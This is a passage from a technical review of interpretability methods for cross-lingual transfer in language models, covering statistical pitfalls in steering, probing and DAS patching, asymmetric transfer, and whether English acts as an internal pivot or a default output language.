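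Suppose that transfer accuracy changes by $b$ per unit of distance, plus noise. Let $\sigma_x^2$ be the variance of distance and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the variance of the noise. Then

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma_x^2}{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}.$$

An $r^2$ of 0.43 means the signal variance is 0.75 times the noise variance, and an $r^2$ of 0.22 means it is 0.28 times. If the slope and noise stayed the same, a fall in the variance of distance to 37% of its original value would explain the whole drop in $r^2$.

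Rahbar tried to separate the two explanations by removing each possible set of four languages in turn, 2,380 in all. Only two sets weakened the correlation more than the four languages with failed probes did. This is weak evidence that the failed probes are special, because most of the other sets contain languages from the middle of the sample, and removing those doesn't narrow the range. Only three other sets are as distant in total as the failed one, and removing them gave correlations of −0.33, −0.46 and −0.48. The four most distant languages with working probes are not distant enough for a fair comparison.

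The evidence for the remaining trend is also mixed. When Rahbar resampled the thirteen languages, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.77 to +0.18, although a permutation test gave p = 0.025. Probe quality and distance are too closely linked in this sample to show how much each contributes. Separating them would require distant languages with working probes, and probably a search over layers and token positions, because Rahbar fixed both in advance.

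### Counting languages instead of pairs

Rahbar also steered the model along each probe's direction while it read sentences in every language. The score was the margin, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and the baseline was steering with twenty random directions of the same size. Steering with a language's own direction raised the margin by an average of 6.21 nats over this baseline, and steering with another language's direction raised it by 2.85. These gains were widespread, with the own-language gain positive in sixteen of the seventeen languages. The cross-lingual gain was positive in 223 of the 272 pairs, and its average was positive for every source language. A broken intervention therefore cannot explain a missing distance trend.

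The raw steering effect was almost uncorrelated with the distance between languages (r = +0.08), but random directions tended to move the margin more when the languages were further apart (+0.24), perhaps because any push disturbs typologically unusual languages more. After Rahbar subtracted the random baseline, the effect declined with distance (−0.22). This decline has p = 0.0006 if the 272 pairs are treated as independent observations, but p = 0.155 if the seventeen languages are the units.

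A hypothetical example shows why the two values differ so much. Suppose Turkish is the most distant language in the sample, and steering adds 1 nat for the sixteen language pairs with Turkish as the target and 3 nats for every other pair. The low values then fall on distant pairs, which produces a negative correlation between distance and steering effect. If a test shuffles all 272 values freely, the chance that the sixteen low ones land on those sixteen pairs again is about 1 in $10^{25}$, so the correlation looks extremely significant. But the only unusual fact is that one language responds weakly, and the chance that this language is also the most distant one is 1 in 17, or 0.059.

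A language-level permutation test respects this structure:

1. Compute the correlation between the table of steering effects and the table of distances.
2. Shuffle the language names on one table, moving each language's row and column together, and compute the correlation again.
3. Repeat this many times (10,000 in Rahbar's case). The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

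Statisticians call this the Mantel test. *Identification of genes associated with complex traits* describes the test for genetic data and gives the same reason for moving rows and columns together, which is that the entries of a distance table are not independent.

The p-values also show roughly how strong a trend had to be for the study to detect it. A correlation of −0.22 with p = 0.155 implies that shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with the 0.06 expected for 272 independent pairs. A trend would therefore need a correlation of about 0.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and a true correlation of −0.22 would usually go undetected. Rahbar accordingly reports only a failure to find a distance trend in steering, not the absence of one. The trend in probe transfer is much stronger, and none of the 10,000 shuffles matched it.

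The Mantel test treats all languages as interchangeable, although some, such as Hindi and Urdu, are closely related and probably count as less than two independent languages. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) repeats the criticism that the test detects correlations between distances and not dependence in general. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* describes a dispute about the test's error rates, including a simulation in which it gave false positives when traits spread between neighbouring languages. An alternative is to resample whole languages, as *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) did with its 24 languages. Either method is safer than treating pairs as independent. The choice also matters well beyond steering. For example, *Donors and Recipients* (2025) computed correlations over ordered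 pairs when it found that fine-tuning gains transfer less between syntactically distant languages.

### The highest cosine that two noisy directions can reach

Unreliable estimates also distort comparisons between the directions themselves. A low cosine between the English and Hindi number directions may mean that the model encodes number differently in the two languages, or that one of the estimated directions is mostly noise. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) treated a low cosine between concept vectors as a sign that the concepts are unrelated. That inference is justified only when both vectors are reliable.

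Suppose both languages have exactly the same true direction $d$, of length 1. The estimates are $a = d + e_A$ in language A and $b = d + e_B$ in language B, where the errors are independent and have expected squared lengths $s_A$ and $s_B$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to $d$. Two separate estimates from language A therefore have a dot product of about 1 and squared lengths of about $1 + s_A$, so their cosine is

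$$r_A = \frac{1}{1 + s_A}.$$

The estimates from the two languages also have a dot product of about 1, but different lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+s_A)(1+s_B)}} = \sqrt{r_A r_B}.$$

If the true directions in two languages have a cosine of $\rho$, the expected cosine between their estimates is $\rho\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the cosines between repeated estimates within each language. If these are 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Hindi, the estimates will have a cosine of about 0.6 even when the true directions are identical.

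Researchers usually measure agreement within a language by splitting the data in half, estimating a direction from each half and taking the cosine between the two. The cosine between languages normally uses all the data, so the agreement within each language must be corrected for the smaller samples. Doubling the data halves the squared error, which turns $r$ into $2r/(1+r)$, the Spearman-Brown correction. Agreements of 0.9 and 0.4 become 0.947 and 0.571, and the ceiling rises from 0.6 to 0.74. A researcher who observes a cosine of 0.6 between languages and compares it with the uncorrected ceiling would conclude that the directions are identical. Dividing by the corrected ceiling instead gives a cosine of 0.6/0.74 = 0.81, an angle of about 35 degrees.

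This division is risky when a reliability is low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied the equivalent correction to two measures of how hard training images are. The corrected correlations were above 1, which is impossible, in 70 of 100 image classes, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by the upper end of their confidence intervals. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) likewise treats an effect with split-half reliability below 0.3 as impossible to resolve, so a low correlation with it is not evidence that there is no relationship.

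A low cosine is more informative when reliability is high. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used the same formula to show that noise would reduce correlations between models by at most a quarter on one benchmark, so noise could not explain the correlations near zero. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its steering vectors, but 0.45 to 0.84 for some of its image vectors. Comparisons involving those image vectors need a much lower ceiling.

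A noisy direction is also worse for steering. The cosine between an estimate and the true direction is about $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.95 for English and 0.63 for Hindi in the example. If both languages respond equally to the true direction, steering either language with the English estimate produces 95% of the best possible effect, and steering with the Hindi estimate produces 63%. Estimation noise alone then creates an asymmetry, in which transfer from Hindi to English looks weak and the English estimate works better in Hindi than Hindi's own.

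Sentence pairs that individually agree poorly with a steering vector can still give a reliable direction if there are enough of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which indicates how well one direction fits every example. If the true difference has length 1 and each pair has an independent error with a squared length of 9, this cosine is only about 0.33 with 100 pairs, yet the average over those pairs has a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction.

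### Sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Reliability differs greatly between real languages. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measures it for sentiment in three versions of Gemma 4 and in AfroLlama. Local authors wrote 100 pairs of messages in each language, on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. Said and colleagues chose a layer using ten topics. They then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, estimated a difference of means at the last token from each group, and took the cosine between the two estimates. The last two columns below give the ceilings that follow from their values after the Spearman-Brown correction.

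| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba | Ceiling, English and Hausa | Ceiling, English and Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.101 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 0.762 | 0.399 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.598 | 0.185 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.329 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The values for Gemma 4 E4B in English and Yoruba almost match the 0.9 and 0.4 in the example. An observed cosine of 0.4 between the two languages would therefore suggest different directions in E4B, but it would be the highest possible value in Gemma 4 E2B. These ceilings are only illustrative, because Said and colleagues chose a separate layer for each language and did not compare directions between languages. A real comparison would need to use the same layer for both languages. The E2B value for Yoruba, with an interval from −0.100 to 0.302, is also too uncertain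 for any correction based on it to mean much.

Probe accuracy hid most of this difference. In E2B, a Yoruba probe still reached 62.5% accuracy at the layer where the direction's agreement was 0.101. The three languages ranked in the same order in all 77 complete comparisons across models and divisions of the topics, so the order doesn't depend on one particular division. The cause is unclear. Yoruba words split into more tokens than Hausa or English words, which may contribute, but three languages are too few to separate this effect from that of the amount of training text.

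Said and colleagues also found a direction that was reliable because it tracked sentence length. When they averaged over all tokens, AfroLlama's most reliable Yoruba direction had an agreement of 0.943, but its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. Probe weights were less reliable than differences of means in all 23 comparisons. In E2B, the agreement for English was 0.516 with probe weights and 0.858 with differences of means, and for Yoruba it was −0.016 and 0.105. Comparing languages through their probe weights therefore lowers the ceiling further.

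The ceiling assumes that the errors in the two languages are independent, and translated data break this assumption. Said and colleagues translated the native Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the directions from the original and the returned texts. The cosine exceeded the ceiling in all fifteen comparisons (0.889 against 0.814 in one case), because both sets contain nearly the same sentences and so much the same errors. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a similar effect in a speech model, where shared speakers accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions. Matched translations help remove the language offset, but they can also make two languages' directions look more alike than they are. A researcher can avoid this by estimating the English direction from one half of the topics and the Hindi direction from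 the other.

### Learned directions that exceed whole-state patching

DAS training can make a learned direction's effect larger than any effect the model produces on real text. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared such directions with whole-state patching, which involves no training. They measured the log odds of the donor's answer over the base's answer. The total effect $T$ is the change in these log odds when the donor input replaces the base input. At the last layer and last token, whole-state patching has an effect of exactly $T$, because the log odds then depend only on the patched activation.

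Let $\Delta$ be the donor's activation minus the base's, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation. For small changes, adding a vector $v$ moves the log odds by about $w^\top v$. Any subspace $U$ splits $\Delta$ into the part inside it and the part outside it, and their effects add up to that of the whole:

$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top UU^\top\Delta + w^\top(I - UU^\top)\Delta$$

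Patching a subspace can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the part of the change outside the subspace has the opposite effect. Let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ be the difference between the two inputs' activations, and let $w = (1, 1)$ be the output's weights on the two coordinates. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, and so does patching along $(1, 0)$, the direction of the actual difference. Suppose the learned direction is $(0.924, 0.383)$, halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$. Patching along it moves the activation by $(0.854, 0.354)$, which has an effect of 1.207, while the remainder, $(0.146, -0.354)$, has an effect of −0.207. The second coordinate is the same for both inputs, but patching along the learned direction changes it, and that changes the output. When $w$ is at a right angle to $\Delta$, this becomes the dormant pathway described by Makelov and colleagues.

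DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the donor's answer becomes more probable, even after the effect has passed $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last layer in fourteen models on up to 90 tasks. The learned direction's effect exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ depending on the model. The excess usually remained on held-out examples, so overfitting to particular words is not the main cause.

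They then changed only the training objective. Starting from the same initial directions, they used a squared error to match each example's total effect, and the learned effect ended up a median of 3.0% from $T$. In earlier layers, training to match $T$ did not solve the problem, because a single site usually carries only part of the total effect. In six smaller models, over all sites that the change of input reached, the effect of cross-entropy DAS exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.11$T$. With the squared error and $T$ as the target, the median excess was 0.09$T$. The excess almost disappeared when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. An untrained difference of means also stayed close to that effect on most tasks.

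These results are for one language at a time, but they imply that the diagonal of a transfer matrix may be too large when researchers train with cross-entropy. Suppose English and Hindi activations both change by $(1, 0)$ between singular and plural, while the gradient is $(1, 1)$ in English and $(1, -1)$ in Hindi. The learned English direction has an effect of 1.207 in English and 0.5 in Hindi, so 41% seems to transfer. The difference of means has an effect of 1 in both languages, so it transfers completely. Comparing the learned direction with whole-state patching in each language would reveal the inflated English effect. This problem matters for existing transfer results from DAS.

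Interchange accuracy counts correct answers, so it can miss cases where a learned direction's effect exceeds $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 317 such cases at the last layer in which both the direction and whole-state patching got every test example right, so their accuracy was identical even though their effects differed.

### Choosing what to divide by

The effect of an intervention depends on how well the researcher estimated the source direction, how strongly the target language responds, and how much the two languages share. A simple model multiplies the three:

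$$M_{ij} = q_i\, s_j\, \rho_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the direction from language $i$, $s_j$ is the response of language $j$ to a perfect direction of its own, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the degree of sharing, which is 1 when $i = j$. Each normalisation removes only some of the unwanted factors.

Suppose the English direction has a quality of 0.95 and the Hindi direction 0.63, as in the reliability example. A perfect direction moves the verb margin by 4 nats in English and 2 in Hindi, and sharing is 0.8 both ways. If patching the whole state within each language also moves the margin by 4 and 2 nats, the results are as follows.

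| | English to Hindi | Hindi to English |
|---|---|---|
| Raw effect (nats) | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| Divided by the source language's own effect | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Divided by the target language's own effect | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| Divided by whole-state patching in the target | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Which way transfer looks stronger depends on the denominator, even though the languages share the concept equally. Dividing by the source's own effect, as Boguraev and colleagues do, cancels the quality of the source direction but not the difference in how strongly the languages respond. Dividing by the target's own effect cancels the difference in response but not differences in the quality of the directions, so a badly estimated target direction makes transfer look excellent. Dividing by the effect of whole-state patching also cancels the target's response, and it needs no estimated direction, but a poor source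 direction still lowers the score.

Using two of these denominators together recovers the degree of sharing. The English direction achieves 0.76 of the effect of whole-state patching in Hindi and 0.95 in English, so the ratio is 0.76/0.95 = 0.80. The Hindi direction gives 0.50/0.63, which is also about 0.80. This works only if the effects multiply and the objective used to find the direction did not reward larger effects. In the earlier DAS example, the same calculation gives 0.41 even though the activations change identically in both languages.

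Whole-state patching is a fair denominator only if donor and base are in the same language and differ only in number. It is also easier to compare with interchange interventions than with steering, because the effect of steering grows with a strength the researcher chooses. At a site where whole-state patching does almost nothing, the ratio is meaningless. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend not taking a learned effect at such a site as evidence that the network uses it.

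The random baseline should be subtracted from each language's score before dividing one score by another. If English steering adds 6 nats in English and 3 in Hindi, while random directions add nothing in English and 2 in Hindi, the raw ratio is 0.5. But only 1 of the 3 nats in Hindi is specific to the direction, so the corrected ratio is 0.17. Rahbar's averages already have the baseline subtracted. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* reports results for random vectors of matching strength next to those for the target language's own direction, which allows the same correction.

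### Floors, ceilings and different starting margins

The same effect can produce very different scores if the languages start from different margins. In the constructed experiment at the start, a push towards the singular switched 80 of 100 English verbs and 3 of 100 Hindi ones. Suppose the push lowers the plural verb's margin by 2.84 nats in both languages. If English margins average 2.0 nats with a standard deviation of 1, 80% of them fall below zero. If Hindi margins average 4.7 nats with the same spread, only 3% do. The whole gap in switched verbs could therefore arise because the model is more confident about Hindi verbs, even if the direction acts the same way in both languages.

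Probabilities have a similar problem. If the plural and singular forms are the only options, a margin of 1 nat corresponds to a plural probability of 0.73 and a margin of 4 nats to 0.98. Lowering both margins by 2 nats reduces the first probability by 0.46 and the second by 0.10. Margins in nats, which Rahbar used, avoid this distortion, although summing log-probabilities over whole sentences may still give larger margins in languages where a verb splits into many tokens, because each token can add to the difference.

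A floor causes the opposite problem. If the model chooses the plural verb for only 60 of 100 plural Hindi subjects, at most 60 can switch to the singular. The Chinese past-tense result of Zhang and colleagues had such a floor. Restricting the test to sentences the model gets right makes the counts comparable but selects different kinds of sentence in each language, perhaps only short ones in Hindi. Researchers should therefore report the starting accuracy and margins for each language, and steer at several strengths. If the margin falls by the same amount per unit of strength in both languages, the direction acts equally on both, even if the number of switched verbs differs.

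Whether equal shifts count as equal transfer depends on whether transfer is measured in nats or as a share of the effect of changing the subject's number. If replacing a plural subject with a singular one moves the margin from 2 to −2 nats in English and from 4.7 to −4.7 in Hindi, the total effects are 4 and 9.4 nats. The English direction shifts the margin by 2.84 nats in both languages, which is 71% of the total effect in English but 30% in Hindi.

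## Why an intervention can transfer in one direction only

Steering can transfer from one language to another but not back, even when the steering directions are well estimated and the score treats both languages alike. The effect depends on the source language's steering direction and on how the later layers respond to text in the target language, and swapping the languages changes both.

### The effect of a borrowed direction

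Let $u_A$ be a unit vector along the difference between plural and singular activations in language A. This is A's written direction, because the earlier layers write number along it. Let $y_B(h)$ be the margin between the plural and singular verb in language B, and let $r_B$ be the gradient of this margin with respect to the activation. This is B's reading direction, since a small push changes B's verb most when it points along $r_B$. Steering a B sentence by $\alpha$ along A's direction gives

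$$y_B(h + \alpha u_A) - y_B(h) \approx \alpha\, r_B^\top u_A.$$

The transfer matrix per unit step therefore has the entries

$$M_{AB} = r_B^\top u_A, \qquad M_{BA} = r_A^\top u_B.$$

The effect of language A's intervention on language B depends on A's written direction and B's reading direction, while the reverse effect depends on B's written direction and A's reading direction, so the two can differ. They are equal if every language's reading direction is the same multiple of its written direction, because both effects are then that multiple of $u_A^\top u_B$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the written directions. If the only difference is that one language responds twice as strongly as the other, the effects differ by a factor of two, and dividing each by the target language's effect on itself removes the difference. This division does not help when a language's written and reading directions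 point different ways.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives some evidence that the individual dimensions that detect a concept hardly overlap with those that push the output towards it. The paper uses "read" for detecting a concept and "write" for driving the output, but this section uses those words differently. The paper compares single coordinates and takes the output side from the model's final weights, so it doesn't measure how the middle layers respond.

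An interchange intervention adds another factor. Let $\Delta_B$ be the full difference between a plural and a singular activation in B. Copying the coordinate along $u_A$ from a B plural into a B singular changes the verb margin by

$$(r_B^\top u_A)(u_A^\top \Delta_B).$$

The swap fails if B's verb doesn't respond to A's direction, and also if B's subjects don't differ along it.

### A shared coordinate that only one language uses

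Let $n$ be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. In language A, the activation is $(n, 0)$ and the verb depends on the first coordinate, $x_1$. In language B, the activation is $(n, n)$ and the verb depends on the second coordinate, $x_2$. The written directions are (1, 0) for A and (0.71, 0.71) for B, and the reading directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A unit step has these effects:

| Source ↓ / target → | A | B |
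|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A probe on $x_1$ with its threshold at 0 labels every subject correctly in both languages. Yet steering along A's direction does not change B's verb at any strength. Steering transfers completely from B to A, since adding B's full difference of means, (2, 2), moves a singular subject in A from (−1, 0) to (1, 2), which makes A's verb plural.

As in the earlier two-coordinate example, B does not use $x_1$, the coordinate it shares with A, but it still uses number through its own copy. The success from B to A does not show that B uses $x_1$, only that B's sentences vary along a coordinate that A's verb depends on.

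Swapping coordinates instead of steering preserves the asymmetry but changes the size of the effect. Swapping the coordinate along B's direction between two A sentences moves A's margin by $0.71 \times 1.41 = 1$, half the shift of 2 that a real change in grammatical number produces. Swapping the coordinate along A's direction between two B sentences still has no effect.

### Unequal languages or one-way sharing

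Differences in estimation quality and responsiveness can also make a transfer matrix asymmetric. In the earlier model, $M_{ij} = q_i s_j \rho_{ij}$, where $q_i$ is the quality of the source direction, $s_j$ is the response of the target language and $\rho_{ij}$ is the degree of sharing. Even if sharing is mutual, so that $\rho_{ij} = \rho_{ji}$, unequal values of $q$ and $s$ can produce any ratio between the two off-diagonal entries for a pair of languages, as long as neither entry is zero.

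With three languages, the researcher can multiply the entries around a loop in both directions:

$$M_{AB}M_{BC}M_{CA} \quad\text{and}\quad M_{AC}M_{CB}M_{BA}.$$

Each product contains every language's $q$ and $s$ exactly once, so if sharing is mutual, the products are equal no matter how much $q$ and $s$ differ between languages. A clear difference between the products means that sharing itself is one-way, or that effects do not multiply as the model assumes.

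The constructed matrix for English, Spanish and Hindi gives $0.55 \times 0.10 \times 0.45 = 0.025$ for the loop from English through Spanish and Hindi, and $0.03 \times 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.007$ for the reverse. The ratio of 3.4 is weak evidence of one-way sharing because it depends heavily on the 3 Hindi verbs in 100 that switched. A 95% interval for that share runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and at 8.5% the reverse product would be 0.020. Shares of switched verbs also don't multiply the way margins do. A study would need margins and several hundred sentences per entry to use this test.

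### Mutual transfer across fifteen languages

The broadest test so far suggests that transfer in trained models is mostly mutual, although very lopsided transfer matrices are possible in principle. Boguraev and colleagues studied mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion) and two Llama-3.2 models (1 and 3 billion). Besides number agreement, they tested whether a pronoun matches the gender of a name, and filler-gap sentences such as "I know what she saw", where the verb's object comes before it. For each language, layer and position in the sentence, they used DAS to learn a single direction, then tested it in every other language on 100 held-out pairs. The score measures how much a swap raises the probability of the donor's answer relative to the base's.

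Cross-lingual transfer beat two controls in all three constructions. One control kept the sentences but replaced the verb forms with unrelated words such as *dog* and *give*. The other applied directions learned for one construction to a different one. The number directions also mostly worked on verbs not used in training, such as *has* and *have* after training on *is* and *are*, so they do more than translate particular words. For filler-gap sentences, the effect on verbs not used in training was mostly not significant.

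At all nine positions tested, transfer weakened as the syntactic distance between the languages increased. However, this distance is the same in both directions, so it can explain why transfer between English and Russian is weak but not why it works better in one direction.

Boguraev and colleagues measured sending and receiving separately by treating each transfer matrix as a network, with a link from language $i$ to language $j$ if $M_{ij}$ exceeds a threshold. They counted each language's outgoing and incoming links over a range of thresholds and combined the counts into one score for sending and one for receiving. They did this only for mGPT, whose training data are public. The intervals in the table are standard approximations based on the number of languages.

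| | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Correlation of sending and receiving | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.97 | −0.47 to 0.90 |
| Correlation of both roles' average with typological centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Languages that transfer well to others also tend to receive transfer well. Boguraev and colleagues call these languages hubs, and hubs tend to be most similar to the rest of the sample. The authors describe the correlations as suggestive, and for filler-gap sentences the data are compatible with no relationship.

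One-way transfer between particular languages may not show up in hub scores, because each score is a sum over all partners. Suppose the effects from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are 0.8 each, and the three reverse effects are 0.1 each. Every language then sends 0.9 in total and receives 0.9, although every pair is strongly one-way. Detecting this requires the individual entries. The loop products above would show it, since they are $0.8^3 = 0.512$ in one direction and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ in the other.

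### Useful sources that respond poorly

*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* reports the clearest asymmetry. The task was to continue a literal image caption, and another language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. In Qwen3-8B, directions estimated from Bengali raised the success rate in other languages by 22.6 percentage points on average, while directions from other languages lowered it by 0.7 points in Bengali. German showed the reverse pattern. Its directions raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points, while directions from other languages raised it by 19.4 points in German. These figures cover idiom, metaphor and irony, the categories available in all six languages.

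Part of this contrast arises because each language's source average excludes that language as a target. Bengali is the worst target, so it lowers every source average except its own. Even if directions from all six languages were equally good, Bengali would have the highest source average, and the correlation between source and target averages would be exactly −1.

This bias can be removed by assuming that each gain is an overall mean plus a source part and a target part. With six languages, let $R$ and $C$ be a language's source and target averages minus the overall mean. Its source part is then

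$$a = \frac{R + C/5}{24/25}.$$

For Bengali in Qwen3-8B, $R = 9.7$ and $C = -13.6$, so $a = 7.3$. The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Bengali's gain as a source | Bengali's gain as a target | Bengali's source part | Correlation of source and target parts, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.1 | 1.8 | +1.5 | −0.31 |
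| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.09 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 10.5 | 6.0 | +3.4 | 0.04 |

After the correction, good sources are poor targets only in Qwen3-8B. In Llama, Bengali is an average source that looked strong only because of the omitted target. In the other models, a language's strength as a source is a poor predictor of its strength as a target. This still differs from the positive correlations in mGPT, but six languages are too few for a firm conclusion.

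Bengali's weakness as a target in Qwen3-8B probably has little to do with sharing. Bengali's own direction raised the rate only from 1.1% to 2.9%. Even when the prompt explicitly asked for the figure of speech, the model produced it in only 20.8% of Bengali outputs, compared with 44.7 to 65.9% in the other languages. The judge was also less accurate in Bengali, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 75.8 to 87.0, against 86.0 to 99.5 elsewhere. In the model above, $s$ is small for Bengali whichever direction is used.

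Bengali's strength as a source is harder to interpret. The directions contrast figurative text with image captions, so they may also encode genre or register. Averaged directions for the wrong figures of speech still raised the success rate in English and Chinese by 6.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the right ones. A direction could therefore look like an excellent source of metaphor because it pushes away from captions, but nobody ran this control on the Bengali directions alone.

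### English as an internal pivot

A common explanation for asymmetry is that models trained mostly on English convert other languages into an English-like code in their middle layers. The write-read model shows what this predicts. Suppose that at an early layer English encodes number on $x_1$ and Hindi on $x_2$. A later component copies $x_2$ into $x_1$ when the text is Hindi, and both verbs then depend on $x_1$. Pushes at the early layer have these effects:

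| Source ↓ / target → | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 |
| Hindi | 0 | 1 |

After the copy, both languages carry number on $x_1$ and all four entries are 1. A pivot therefore makes English a good source and a poor target only in layers before the conversion. The constructed English and Hindi experiment has the opposite asymmetry, with the English direction failing in Hindi and the Hindi direction working in English. If a real study found that pattern, a pivot of this kind would not explain it.

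In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct causal evidence on English representations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions in parallel translations and picked those it answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Then they copied the activation at one token from the English run into the run that failed. The reading test Belebele had 148 such questions for Italian, and patching the second-to-last prompt token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of them.

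Some of that effect is unrelated to the question's meaning, because the English activation may carry the letter of the right answer. As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues patched in activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. Patching from the matching question gave a correction rate 41.2 percentage points higher, so patching the middle layers evidently transfers content as well.

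They did not test the reverse, though they could have. The model answered 723 of the 900 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. If 148 were correct only in English, 575 were correct in both and 49 only in Italian. Copying Italian activations into the English runs for those 49 questions would show whether the repair works both ways. Without that experiment, the result fits a shared code as well as it fits a pivot, because the selected questions are all ones the model answered correctly in English and incorrectly in the other language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) has the same limitation, since English is its only source language.

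When English is tested as both a source and a target, it has no special advantage as a source. In the figurative-language study, the source part for English was 2.4 to 4.3 points below average in three models and about average in Llama. The study steered at 40 to 55% of the network's depth, where we would expect little asymmetry even if the model used a pivot. The result is therefore stronger evidence against English being a privileged source than against a pivot in general.

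Much of the evidence for a pivot comes from probes that estimate which language an intermediate activation is "in". *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the logit lens with two other probes on the same activations, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tuned lens uses a correction learned separately for each layer to predict the final activation, then applies the output layer. The Gaussian mixture model compares the activation with the typical activations of each language.

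In the later layers, the logit lens gave much more probability to English, while the tuned lens and the mixture model favoured the language of the task. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, so it may pull activations towards the output language. The mixture model learns from activations labelled by input language, so it is probably biased towards the language of the prompt.

When translating between two non-English languages, Llama-2 kept fairly high probabilities for English words, Aya-23 kept lower ones, and Apertus, a more multilingual model, kept the lowest. According to the mixture model, Aya-23 passed through a temporary English phase, while the latent language in Apertus was almost never English when it differed from the prompt's language. Bayazit and colleagues also tracked OLMo-2 and Apertus through pretraining and found that the language estimates from the logit lens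 and the mixture model rarely matched at any stage.

The study included no interventions, and there is no ground truth for a latent language, so it can't establish which probe is right. But it does mean that a logit-lens plot full of English words is weak support for an English pivot. Such a plot shows that English words are easy to decode from the activation, which is evidence that English is present there. Testing whether the model needs an English-like code requires interventions, ideally in early and middle layers and in both directions.

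### English as a default output

English could also be special at the network's output, as the language a model writes by default. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied translation between English and ten other languages in both directions. They used activation patching to find attention heads that carry the target language and, separately, heads that carry the instruction to preserve meaning. To find the language heads, they corrupted the worked examples in the prompt by mixing target languages. To find the meaning heads, they replaced each example's translation with a random sentence in the right language. The two sets of heads barely overlapped.

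Lasnier and colleagues then removed the most important heads from Gemma-3-12B. Removing 1% of the language heads made the model unable to write in the required language when it translated out of English, and translation quality collapsed. When it translated into English, the output stayed in English whichever heads they removed. Quality still fell, sharply when they removed the meaning heads and more gradually when they removed the language heads. Removing random heads did not have these effects. They suggest that English is a strong default from pretraining, which the language heads must override.

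A default toward English can hide a dependence that exists in both directions. Suppose the language heads add 5 to the score of the required language, and English always gets an extra 2. When French is required, it leads English by $5 - 2 = 3$ with the heads and trails by 2 without them. When English is required, it leads French by $5 + 2 = 7$ with the heads and still leads by 2 without them. The heads contribute 5 in both cases, but counting outputs in the right language shows a large effect in French and none in English. As with other floor and ceiling effects, measuring the margin would show that English depends on the heads too.

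Two details make the explanation that the model defaults to English less certain. Without the language heads, the model switched between several languages within a sentence when a language other than English was required, which a simple default to English doesn't predict. The instruction to translate was also in English, so the prompt could have favoured English output. Repeating the ablation with French or Chinese instructions would separate the effect of the prompt from that of pretraining. Testing translation between two non-English languages would also help, since all twenty directions in the study had English on one side.

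The English default also seems to affect which language appears, not how easily English responds to influence from other languages. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) measured priming, in which a sentence in one language changes how a model handles the next sentence in another. Priming worked both into and out of English, but it was stronger when English was the target. The English sentences came from a different benchmark, which may account for some of the gap. Still, an English default should have little effect on a direction that changes only grammatical number. It matters mainly for whole-state patches and for directions that contain a language offset, where pushing towards English is easier than pushing away from it.

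### Categories that one language lacks

Languages can also divide the same concept into different categories. English has singular and plural, and Arabic also has a dual, for exactly two. Boguraev and colleagues mention that the dual might disrupt transfer from English to Arabic, but none of the languages in their number-agreement test has a dual in ordinary use.

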